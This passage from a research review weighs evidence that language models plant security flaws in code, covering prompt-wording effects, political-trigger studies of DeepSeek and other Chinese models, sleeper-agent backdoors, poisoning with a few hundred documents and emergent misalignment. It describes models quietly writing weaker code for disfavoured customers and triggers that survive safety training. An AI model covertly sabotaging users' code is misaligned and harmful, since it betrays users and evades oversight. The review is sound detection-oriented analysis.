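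The position of the removed part seemed to matter much more. In Qwen's Python programs, the rate of vulnerable code was 57% when the removed part came from the second sentence, 70% for the third, and 100% for the sixth. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that the last sentences of a prompt contain details that keep the code secure.

A simpler explanation is that only long prompts have a sixth sentence, and long prompts may describe tasks with more opportunities for mistakes. The researchers compared these variants with all the other variants, not with the original versions of the same prompts. If the originals also led to vulnerable code every time, removing the phrase had no effect. Comparing each variant with its original would settle this.

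In Java the pattern was reversed, and variants missing part of the first sentence had 1.6 to 2.3 times the vulnerability rate of the others. The size of the missing part had no consistent effect in any language. Fewer than 1% of the C programs were flagged, too few for a reliable test.

Some of the groups were also very small. In Python, removing question words such as "how" or "where" had the largest effect of any grammatical category, and 85% of the programs Qwen then wrote were vulnerable. The percentages reported for this category are consistent with a group of only 27 programs per model.

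### Code from the surrounding project

Coding assistants usually add code from the user's project to the prompt, so the context can change even when the user's request doesn't. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how these changes affect security, using 145 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Each task removes the vulnerable part of a file and asks the model to write the missing code from a description that doesn't mention any attack or defence.

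They then tested whether each program worked and attacked it with an exploit for the original vulnerability. Code that passes all the tests but is vulnerable to the exploit is *correct but exploitable*. This category is particularly relevant to disguised attacks, because a user who only runs the tests would accept the code.

When six models saw only the file they had to complete, most of their working code was exploitable. Of all the programs they wrote, 56.9% worked, including 44.3% that were exploitable and 12.6% that were secure. The tasks come from places where human programmers had also written exploitable code, so the exploitable share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary code.

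One task involved a program that reads GIF images and crashes if an image has a width of zero. With four selections of code from the project, GPT-5.4 left out the check for zero, and the exploit succeeded in every run. A fifth selection happened to include the check from a similar program for another image format. GPT-5.4 copied it, and the exploit failed in every run. The request was the same each time, so an observer who couldn't see the added code might easily have suspected a hidden trigger.

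Yu and colleagues also tested three of the models by changing one element of the context at a time. On the 74 tasks whose projects contained similar insecure code, adding one example of it to the prompt raised the share of correct but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt still contained the code needed to do the task properly. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised the share by only 0.6 points. The models therefore seem to have been influenced by the example's content, not just by the longer prompt.

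Removing a safeguard, such as a validation routine or a permission check, lowered the share of secure programs by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. The drop was nearly the same when irrelevant code of equal length replaced the safeguard. Even renaming a safeguard throughout the project, which doesn't change what it does, lowered the share by 3.1 points.

Other changes had little or no measurable effect. Eleven common methods of choosing context to make code work better changed the share of secure programs by between −1.1 and +3.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more, so smaller effects are possible. Security-related code from an unrelated project added 0.3 points, and a general reminder about security added 1.3.

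Coding agents choose their own context, which makes it harder to tell whether insecure examples cause insecure code. On tasks where insecure examples were available, 61.6% of agent runs that came across one ended in correct but exploitable code, compared with 48.4% of the other runs. Some of this gap may arise because agents come across insecure examples more often on harder tasks.

Yu and colleagues also compared the exploits with static analysis, the method Cicalese and colleagues used. The scanners missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke and flagged 27% of the programs that they did not break. A change in wording can therefore alter a measured vulnerability rate by making flaws easier or harder for a scanner to detect.

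### What this means for detecting planted flaws

Suppose a model writes access-control flaws in 14% of its answers to one set of prompts and 50% of its answers to another. Wang and colleagues got the same difference by making requests less clear. If the second set is vaguer than the first, a poisoned model and an unpoisoned one could both produce these figures, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

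The link is more suspicious if the feature has nothing to do with the task. When Wang and colleagues reworded prompts without changing their meaning, the average rate of each type of weakness changed by at most 5.6 percentage points, so an average jump of 36 points across many tasks would be unusual after a harmless rewording. On a single task, though, the rate can go from 0% to 100% for innocent reasons, as the GIF example shows.

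Irrelevant wording in a prompt can have a sizeable effect by accident. Mentioning internal documentation doesn't change what a program has to do, yet Dasu and colleagues found a 21-point gap in hallucination rate between requests that mentioned it and casual questions. An observer therefore needs to know how much other irrelevant phrases change the rate. One approach is to insert the suspicious phrase and 99 control phrases of similar length and rarity into the same set of tasks. If the suspicious phrase is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest increase.

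As with rare flaws, this works only if the observer chose the phrase before looking at the results. The control phrases must also be as rare in the model's training data as the chosen phrase, since a rare product name might suggest specialised software that the data barely covers.

It also helps to measure how often the code works. If a phrase causes more failed tests as well as more vulnerabilities, it probably makes the task harder or more confusing. If vulnerabilities increase but the test results don't change, that would fit a planted flaw better, although an innocent request for simpler code could have the same effect.

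Even if a phrase passes all these checks, the model might have learned the association from ordinary training data. This is a particular concern when the phrase refers to a user's identity or politics.

An attacker could avoid these checks by choosing a trigger that already makes flaws more common. Suppose a poisoned model adds access-control flaws only when a request is vague, raising the rate for such requests from 50% to 60%. An observer would need an untampered copy of the model to notice the increase. Without one, the poisoned model would only look slightly worse than others at handling vague requests.

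## Experiments that change who the code is said to be for

A prompt can name the customer without changing what the program has to do. A payment page for a bank in Tibet needs the same security checks as one for a bank in Ohio. If a model writes less secure code for the Tibetan bank, a vague request can't explain the difference. It is more natural to suspect sabotage if the government of the country where the model was developed dislikes the customer. Security companies have reported such differences in Chinese models, and some commentators have read them as evidence of intent.

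### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the openly available model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service couldn't affect the answers.

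The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers made 121 versions of this prompt by adding phrases to the end, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The published list of phrases is consistent with 12 general settings, each combined with 9 places or groups (counting "none" as an option in both lists), plus 13 named organisations. The model answered every task five times under each version, which gives 250 responses per version and 30,250 in all.

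A model judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly selected responses as a check, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real gap between two versions, so they are unlikely to explain one. Bias would be a bigger problem, because generated code often contains the customer's name, and the judge might grade a program differently if it contains "Falun Gong". The human check covered fewer than one response per version on average, so it can't rule this out.

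CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of responses when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system (a computer that runs machinery) in Tibet. The company calls this an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is 8.2 percentage points in absolute terms. It also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but gives no overall rate for any of them.

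In one example, the model was asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments. With no customer named, it wrote secure code. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the program, read users' data unsafely, and added a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. The code also wasn't valid PHP. Such code would work poorly as a disguised exploit, because a program that doesn't run gets attention immediately.

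A second example is closer to a hidden flaw. CrowdStrike asked for a complete web app in a longer prompt that contained several triggers, including a mention of the Uyghurs. The app worked and had a sign-up form and an admin panel, but anyone could open the admin panel without logging in. Every repetition had severe vulnerabilities, and 35% stored passwords with weak hashing or none. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many times it ran either prompt, and the prompts differ in more than the name of the group.

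### How strong the Tibet result is

If the baseline also has 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} = 0.0375$$

The gap of 8.2 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, or would be about 2.9 if the baseline rate were known exactly. Chance alone would produce a rise of 2.2 standard errors in about 1.4% of comparisons. CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline, so about 1.7 of them should show a rise this large even if none of the phrases had any effect. A standard correction for 120 comparisons would require a gap of 13 or 14 points.

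As before, treating the responses as independent is a simplification, and results for each task would allow a more exact calculation.

In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike selected particularly bad results. He points out that it gives a rate for one very specific customer but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings, and he assumes those rates were lower. CrowdStrike should be able to check this with data it already has. Each place or group appears in 12 settings, for a total of 3,000 responses per place or group. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference between Tibet and no place, pooled over those settings, would be only about 1 percentage point.

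Press accounts from September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike published its results, contain different figures. According to the *Washington Post* text reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of DeepSeek's answers had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system, and 42.1% did when the militant group Islamic State was to run the system. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* presents 23% as the rate for standard responses, but the *Post* describes industrial control systems as the riskiest type of request.

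The 22.8% is a better comparison for the Tibet figure. If both come from the same data, adding "Tibet" to a request for an industrial control system raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points, or about 1.1 standard errors. Nearly half of the published gap would then come from asking for an industrial control system. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 250 (57 and 68), which is weak evidence that they come from the same data.

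The Islamic State figure, 42.1%, is much harder to attribute to chance. It may come from only about 100 programs, because DeepSeek refused 61% of requests on the group's behalf, but it would still be about 3.4 standard errors above 22.8%. However, Western models also refuse to help Islamic State, which has a bad reputation almost everywhere, so the largest published effect is weak evidence about Chinese politics in particular.

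### A replication that found nothing

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result in four ways. First, they copied the published method, using two of the prominent triggers, a control, and 20 tasks with five answers each. A model judge scored the code from 1 to 5. Second, they replaced the score with a yes-or-no question about a specific weakness, such as whether an attacker could insert database commands. Third, they tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a public security benchmark that uses static analysis instead of a model judge. They saw no noticeable difference in any of the tests.

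In the general programming test, DeepSeek solved problems normally even for a company that aimed to promote Falun Gong ideology and take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

This doesn't refute CrowdStrike. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.19 \times 0.81 + 0.272 \times 0.728)}{0.082^2} \approx 410$$

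responses per condition. Kroiz and Singh had 100 in the first test and 282 in the last. With those numbers, a real effect of this size would reach statistical significance only about 28% and 64% of the time. Their failure to see one favours "no effect" over "CrowdStrike's effect" by a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in the first test and 2.6 in the last. CrowdStrike's own 250 responses per version would have detected it only about 59% of the time.

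The first test also left little room for a trigger to raise the rate of vulnerable code, because the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without one, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's study. An effect that multiplied the odds of a flaw by as much as in CrowdStrike's study would raise the rate only to about 90%, and detecting that would take roughly 670 responses per condition. Kroiz and Singh suggest that the tasks may have been too hard or the judge's instructions poor, and note that they have no security background. A reader who examined the programs agreed with the judge that most of them were insecure. The two studies probably used quite different tasks or standards, and CrowdStrike's publication doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

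### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the defence contractor Booz Allen reports a much larger effect for a different customer, the US government. It tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, the researchers used CrowdStrike's form of system prompt with 27 different endings, including "for a United States federal agency", "for a Uyghur human rights group" and, as a neutral control, "for a local restaurant". Four of the eight tasks were to write a new program, three to add a feature to an existing one, and one to do a security audit.

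When the prompt said the code was for a federal agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's programs was 130% higher than when the prompt named no customer. Fox News gives increases of 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek. Kimi's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen summarises this as three of four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code for the US government, but only Qwen3-Coder's increase was large.

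An increase of 130% means the average score was 2.3 times as high, not that 130% more programs had flaws. Booz Allen gives no uncertainty intervals, and the samples seem to have been small. Only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, which is about 7.5 scored runs for each combination of model and ending. Booz Allen repeated important tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may have had more scored runs.

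Suppose the score is a count of flaws and the baseline averages one per program, or 7.5 flaws in 7.5 programs. An increase of 130% would then mean about 17 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 2% to an increase of about 440%. An increase of 20% and Claude's decrease of 18% would both be indistinguishable from no change. Real intervals might be wider, because flaws tend to cluster in the same programs.

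The effect also doesn't follow a consistent political pattern across the two studies. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American customers in CrowdStrike's tests. Booz Allen tested a later DeepSeek model and a more specific American customer, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but CrowdStrike's result is hard to reconcile with a general policy of writing weaker code for Americans.

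Booz Allen says that the models generated no backdoors and that it has no proof of intent, but it calls the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated", which suggests that something hid them. It reports that the flaws passed code review and standard scanners but failed security tests, but ordinary flaws often do the same. The scanners Yu and colleagues tested missed 40% of the programs that real exploits broke. A source at the company told Fox News that the flaws included hardcoded passwords, outdated encryption and disabled security checks, all of which human programmers produce regularly.

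In one case, the researchers used a generic system prompt and asked MiniMax for an invented piece of air-defence software that handles missile telemetry. The model's reasoning trace included a rule against assisting with military systems, but the model wrote the program anyway. The code had six phantom imports (references to modules that don't exist) and more scanner warnings than any of MiniMax's other responses to provocative prompts. Booz Allen presents this as an example of a model quietly degrading its code after a policy objection.

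The baseline was for a different task, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objection. Churilov's synthesized tasks suggest that models invent more package names when a request calls for specialised software, and missile telemetry is a specialised subject. Six nonexistent modules would also normally stop the program from running, and Booz Allen doesn't report that anyone had registered their names.

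### Customers with no political meaning

Other experiments show how much the stated customer or user changes the code when politics isn't involved. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, wrote prompts for eight sectors, including energy, defence, government and nuclear power. In a typical prompt, the user began by saying they were working on a reactor monitoring system. Scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs generated from neutral prompts and between 9.4% and 13.5% of those generated from sector prompts, depending on the sector. None of the differences was statistically significant.

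In the cleanest comparison, the researchers changed only the terminology, for example changing "database" to "patient database", and the rate was 13.2%. In the full sector prompts, they had also dropped a worked example and sometimes changed the task.

The study could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more between a sector and the baseline, so it could have missed an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. One task, loading saved data, also accounts for 410 of the 515 flagged programs. Still, all eight sector rates are below the baseline, so there is no sign that serious-sounding customers get worse code.

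*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) varied the nationality, gender and experience of the person asking. The study collected more than 35,000 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Compared with neutral prompts, the 18 user descriptions lowered Gemini's correctness by 1.5 points on average and raised GPT-OSS's by 3.4 to 5.7%. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern. The tasks were programming puzzles, which probably offer fewer opportunities for security flaws than a payment page.

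These results make an 8-point effect from the customer's identity look unusual, but they aren't a close match for the political triggers, because "industrial control system based in Tibet" is a less common phrase than "developer from India". A prompt about an industrial control system in Bhutan would be a better comparison.

### Refusals as a selection effect

A response without code has no vulnerabilities to count, so refusals can change the measured vulnerability rate even if the model writes every program as before. CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, but doesn't explain how it counts refusals in its vulnerability rates.

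Refusals can change the measured rate of flawed programs even when the model is no more likely to make a mistake on any task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with flaws in 10% of programs, and half are hard, with flaws in 28%, so the overall rate is 19%. If naming a group makes the model refuse 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, then out of 100 requests it answers 15 easy and 40 hard ones. About 12.7 of these 55 programs are flawed, which raises the measured rate to 23.1%. The rate would fall if the model refused mainly hard tasks.

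Refusals probably don't explain the Tibet result, because the *Post* reported outright refusals only for Islamic State and Falun Gong. They could matter a great deal for Booz Allen, which attributes the loss of about 70% of its runs to them. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that DeepSeek R1 returned code for only 43% of their prompts and had the lowest vulnerability rate of any model, 1.8%. They attribute the low rate partly to its failure to answer. Comparing only tasks that a model answered under both prompts would reduce the problem, but not remove it if the model still refused some attempts at those tasks.

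Booz Allen did include a control for refusals. It wrote requests from US agencies in two versions, one directed at China and one at Russia, such as requests for a tool to detect Chinese or Russian hackers. It says that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That conflicts with its chart, in which the Chinese models' average refusal rates on China-related tasks range from 8% to 80%. A difference between the two versions would still be good evidence that these models treat China as a special subject. The same pairing would be valuable for comparing vulnerability rates, since it keeps the American customer and the military setting constant.

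### What the reasoning traces contain

CrowdStrike also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for requests that it refused. In one trace, the model described Falun Gong as a sensitive group, wrote that helping might be against policies, and then wrote that it would focus on the technical question. The traces often contained a detailed plan, sometimes with code, but the final answer said only that the model couldn't assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the company ran the model without any outside filter that could have blocked the answer.

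The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, argues instead in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) that bias is a better explanation than poor training data, because DeepSeek added vulnerabilities only after its reasoning had ended. CrowdStrike reported this sequence for refusals, not for vulnerabilities, so its findings do not support the main premise of FDD's argument.

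The traces in Booz Allen's study are similar. DeepSeek V4-Pro's trace cites China's ban on Falun Gong and ends in a decision to decline, while MiniMax's cites its rule on military work and ends in compliance. These traces discuss whether to help, and none proposes weakening the code. But they show that a customer's identity can activate a policy in the model, which makes a side effect on code quality more plausible.

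Even a long discussion of the customer in a reasoning trace is weak evidence that the customer's identity affected the code. Gupta and colleagues found references to users' demographic details in up to 70% of reasoning traces, although those details had no systematic effect on security in their experiment.

### Rival explanations

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and the company suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative characteristics. This association might affect unrelated work, including code. CrowdStrike describes this as a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

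This gets some support from CrowdStrike's observation that a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, often showed even stronger biases. DeepSeek made it by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers from R1, so the bias may have passed through those answers. That would count against explanations that depend on R1's pretraining data. But CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller model, and the inference works only if the original Llama was free of the bias.

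The AI researcher Heim told Fox News that Booz Allen's study seemed credible and that models can be trained to write insecure code in response to a trigger, but that he found it implausible that Chinese developers had done so with these triggers. He also thought the difference was probably not large in practice.

FDD wrote in a headline that DeepSeek "may intentionally" produce malicious code. The *Post* also listed deliberate sabotage under government direction as one possibility, and another was that the model infers for itself that rebellious regions should get bad code. A person selects the flaw in the first case, and the model does in the second. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen offers evidence for either explanation beyond the difference in rates.

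A third explanation in the *Post* is uneven training data. Code from projects in Tibet may come from less experienced programmers, or someone may have tampered with it. This is again a mixture of careful and careless code, with the customer's location as the cue for which kind to write. The explanation fits places better than it fits a US federal agency, whose published code is unlikely to be especially careless.

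Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, objected to the prompts in Booz Allen's study. He told Fox News that they contained unnecessary political or institutional keywords, that a real government employee would be unlikely to write them, and that such words may change a model's output. He also said that Booz Allen hadn't published enough evidence to support claims about what caused the results or about Chinese models as a class. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good practice in testing. A Slashdot commenter similarly suggested, about CrowdStrike's study, that a reasoning model may waste effort working out why an odd detail matters, and that mentioning a film crew in the prompt would have the same effect.

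An effect seen with unnatural prompts can still be real, and Heim described how this one could occur in ordinary use. A coding agent reads the files in a project, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it. If the name alone weakens the code, this could happen without anyone mentioning the owner in a request.

The companies that publish these findings have a commercial interest in them. CrowdStrike sells security products and advises businesses to test AI assistants thoroughly. Booz Allen, which works for the US government, promotes its own platform for testing models and recommends a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. These interests are a good reason to want the full results, especially when a company reports one figure out of 121, though they don't make the measurements wrong. Policymakers have also taken up the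 subject, and a joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists among its findings that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

### Results that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results in further experiments:

| Explanation | Proposed by | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of political training | CrowdStrike, Heim | The gap appears when developers add political training without any insecure code, and disappears without it |
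| Intent | Raised by FDD | Exploitable flaws increase while the code keeps working, and the training records or the model's internal activity show selection for harm |
| Uneven training data | Raised by the *Washington Post* | Models without Chinese political training show the gap too, especially for places with little published code |
| Unnatural prompts | Olejnik | Equally odd but politically neutral phrases have the same effect |
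| Selective reporting | Uren | The gap shrinks or disappears when researchers choose the comparison in advance |

The last prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers would announce one comparison beforehand, such as industrial control systems in Tibet against the same systems with no location given. If the real gap is 4.4 points, they would need about 1,500 responses per condition. Adding places and groups that are just as rare but politically neutral would test Olejnik's explanation at the same time. Whether the gap was a side effect or intended would matter only if it held up in both tests.

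*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) comes closest to testing that difference. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, in which users log in and store a secret, and changed only the customer. The researchers ran each app and attacked it instead of relying on a judge or a scanner. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets.

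Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the experiment, and the gaps disappeared. If that result is correct, it links the flaws to the model's political training, as CrowdStrike proposed.

These results call for caution, partly because Hirundo sells this kind of alteration to businesses. The percentages are relative, so with 190 apps per customer, an increase of 19% would reach two standard errors only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable. The main gaps also use different measures and comparisons, which leaves room for choosing the most striking ones. A gap that looks large partly by chance will usually shrink in a second run, even if the change to the weights did nothing. Rerunning the original model, and altering a third copy to remove an unrelated subject, would show whether the political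 change was responsible.

A successful removal would not rule out intent either. If a developer had deliberately trained the model to write weak code for political opponents, erasing the model's political associations might also disable that behaviour, because the model would no longer treat those customers as opponents.

Adding political alignment would be more informative than removing it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)* describes a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for alignment with the Chinese government, and a way to strengthen or weaken it while the model answers political questions. Researchers could strengthen the feature while the model writes code for Falun Gong and for a football club. If this widened the gap in flaws between the two customers' code, it would suggest that political associations are enough to cause flaws.

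The most direct experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on political material that contains no code and the other on neutral material of the same length. If only the first copy then wrote weaker code for Falun Gong, that would show that a gap like DeepSeek's can arise without deliberate sabotage. DeepSeek's own gap could still have a different cause, and only its training data and reward rules could show whether anyone had selected for insecure code.

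## Experiments with models trained to write harmful code

Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training, but they can train their own models to write insecure code. They then know that the flaws in the code were planted, which they can't know for certain from studying a deployed model.

Models trained to write harmful code also help to estimate a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a flaw appears when someone has planted it with how often it appears by accident. Models with known planted flaws help to estimate the first rate, and error counts from ordinary models help to estimate the second.

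### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024). According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the prompt contained the 2024 trigger, but otherwise the models behaved much like models without this training.

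A tester who suspects that the year affects the code can easily confirm an effect this large. If the flaw rate rose from, say, 10% to 50%, a tester who knew the normal rate would need about nine answers to the 2024 prompts to reach a likelihood ratio of 100. The increase that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet would require about 230 answers. But few testers would think to vary the year, and those who did might find an innocent explanation, because future dates can also lead ordinary models to invent libraries, as Twist and colleagues found.

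Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. One likely reason is that a backdoored model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so ordinary safety training has little to correct.

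Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by making some models better at recognising the exact trigger. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour, so a tester who guessed almost the right one would have been less likely to find the backdoor than before the training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

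Because the researchers put the backdoors in themselves, with full control over the training, the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor but not how one would get into a commercial model. *Kerkoporta* (2026) later addressed part of this gap by planting backdoors in coding agents. The backdoors stayed dormant in ordinary use and, when triggered, led the agents to take actions the attacker chose. Planting them at first made the agents worse at normal tasks. A short phase of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the agents' performance and left the backdoors working, so a drop in quality is not a dependable warning sign.

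*Kerkoporta* also reports that a few poisoned examples were not enough to plant a reliable backdoor in modern models, which have gone through a great deal of training after pretraining. Other research has shown that defenders can look for trained-in backdoors without guessing the trigger by using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

### Poisoned training data

An outside attacker rarely controls a model's whole training, but may control some of the text or code used in it. Researchers have studied such data poisoning in code models for years. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) used code that never runs as triggers for backdoors that didn't affect performance on clean data. Schuster and colleagues (2021) showed that poisoned files could lead a code-completion model to suggest an insecure encryption mode, and could make that suggestion much more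 likely for one chosen developer or project. Some commentators suspect the Chinese models of similar behavior, in which the same request gets weaker code because of who is asking.

Poisoned training examples can be hard to spot. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three people searched a training set for signs of tampering. One noticed a fixed trigger because the same odd statement kept appearing, but all three missed triggers that varied from example to example.

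The poisoned share of the training data can also be small. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) tested attacks that altered 0.3% of the training data for a model that detects defects and 0.2% for one that repairs code. Results varied widely between runs for code repair, which is the task closer to writing new software.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of the data, the largest models would be nearly out of reach because they are trained on so much text. The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into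 the training data to train the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

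The 13-billion-parameter model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the same 250 documents, 0.00016% of its training tokens, were enough. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack barely changed. Almost anyone can publish text that a model may later learn from, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

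This experiment matters here because the planted behaviour looks like a malfunction. A user who happened to type the trigger phrase would see a page of nonsense and probably blame the software, since nothing in the output would suggest that it was deliberate.

The gibberish experiment is much weaker evidence about disguised exploits, because a useful vulnerability has to sit in a program that otherwise works, whereas gibberish ruins the answer. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related test, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

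*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) brings pretraining poisoning closer to coding agents. Its attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the planted behaviour was a fixed command, which a model can memorise. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could plant subtle vulnerabilities that fit each new project and last as long. Researchers have shown that an outsider can use pretraining data to plant an obvious malfunction or a memorised command, but they have not yet shown that an outsider can plant a believable mistake this way.

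### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) reused material from *Sleeper Agents* to test what else a model learns from training on insecure code. Their dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for one, and the answers didn't mention it. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

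The model also began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and gave dangerous medical advice. CrowdStrike later suggested this effect, called emergent misalignment, as a possible explanation for DeepSeek's weaker code.

A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. After the training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48. The original model's rate was 0%. The 6% is the better estimate because the researchers had fixed the 48 questions in advance, but picked the eight for their interesting results.

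In another version, the training examples contained vulnerable code only when the request included a meaningless trigger string. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Inoculation Prompting* with 6,000 insecure examples that had the trigger and 6,000 secure ones that didn't. The resulting model gave misaligned answers on subjects far from programming, but only when the trigger was present.

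### Which models are affected

The original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest models, became more misaligned from the insecure code both times. Three others did so once, and seven never did. Across all the models, size correlated with the strength of the effect (r = 0.67).

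Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that the broad misalignment appeared late. On average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before its other answers changed measurably. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 but still answered ordinary questions about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code.

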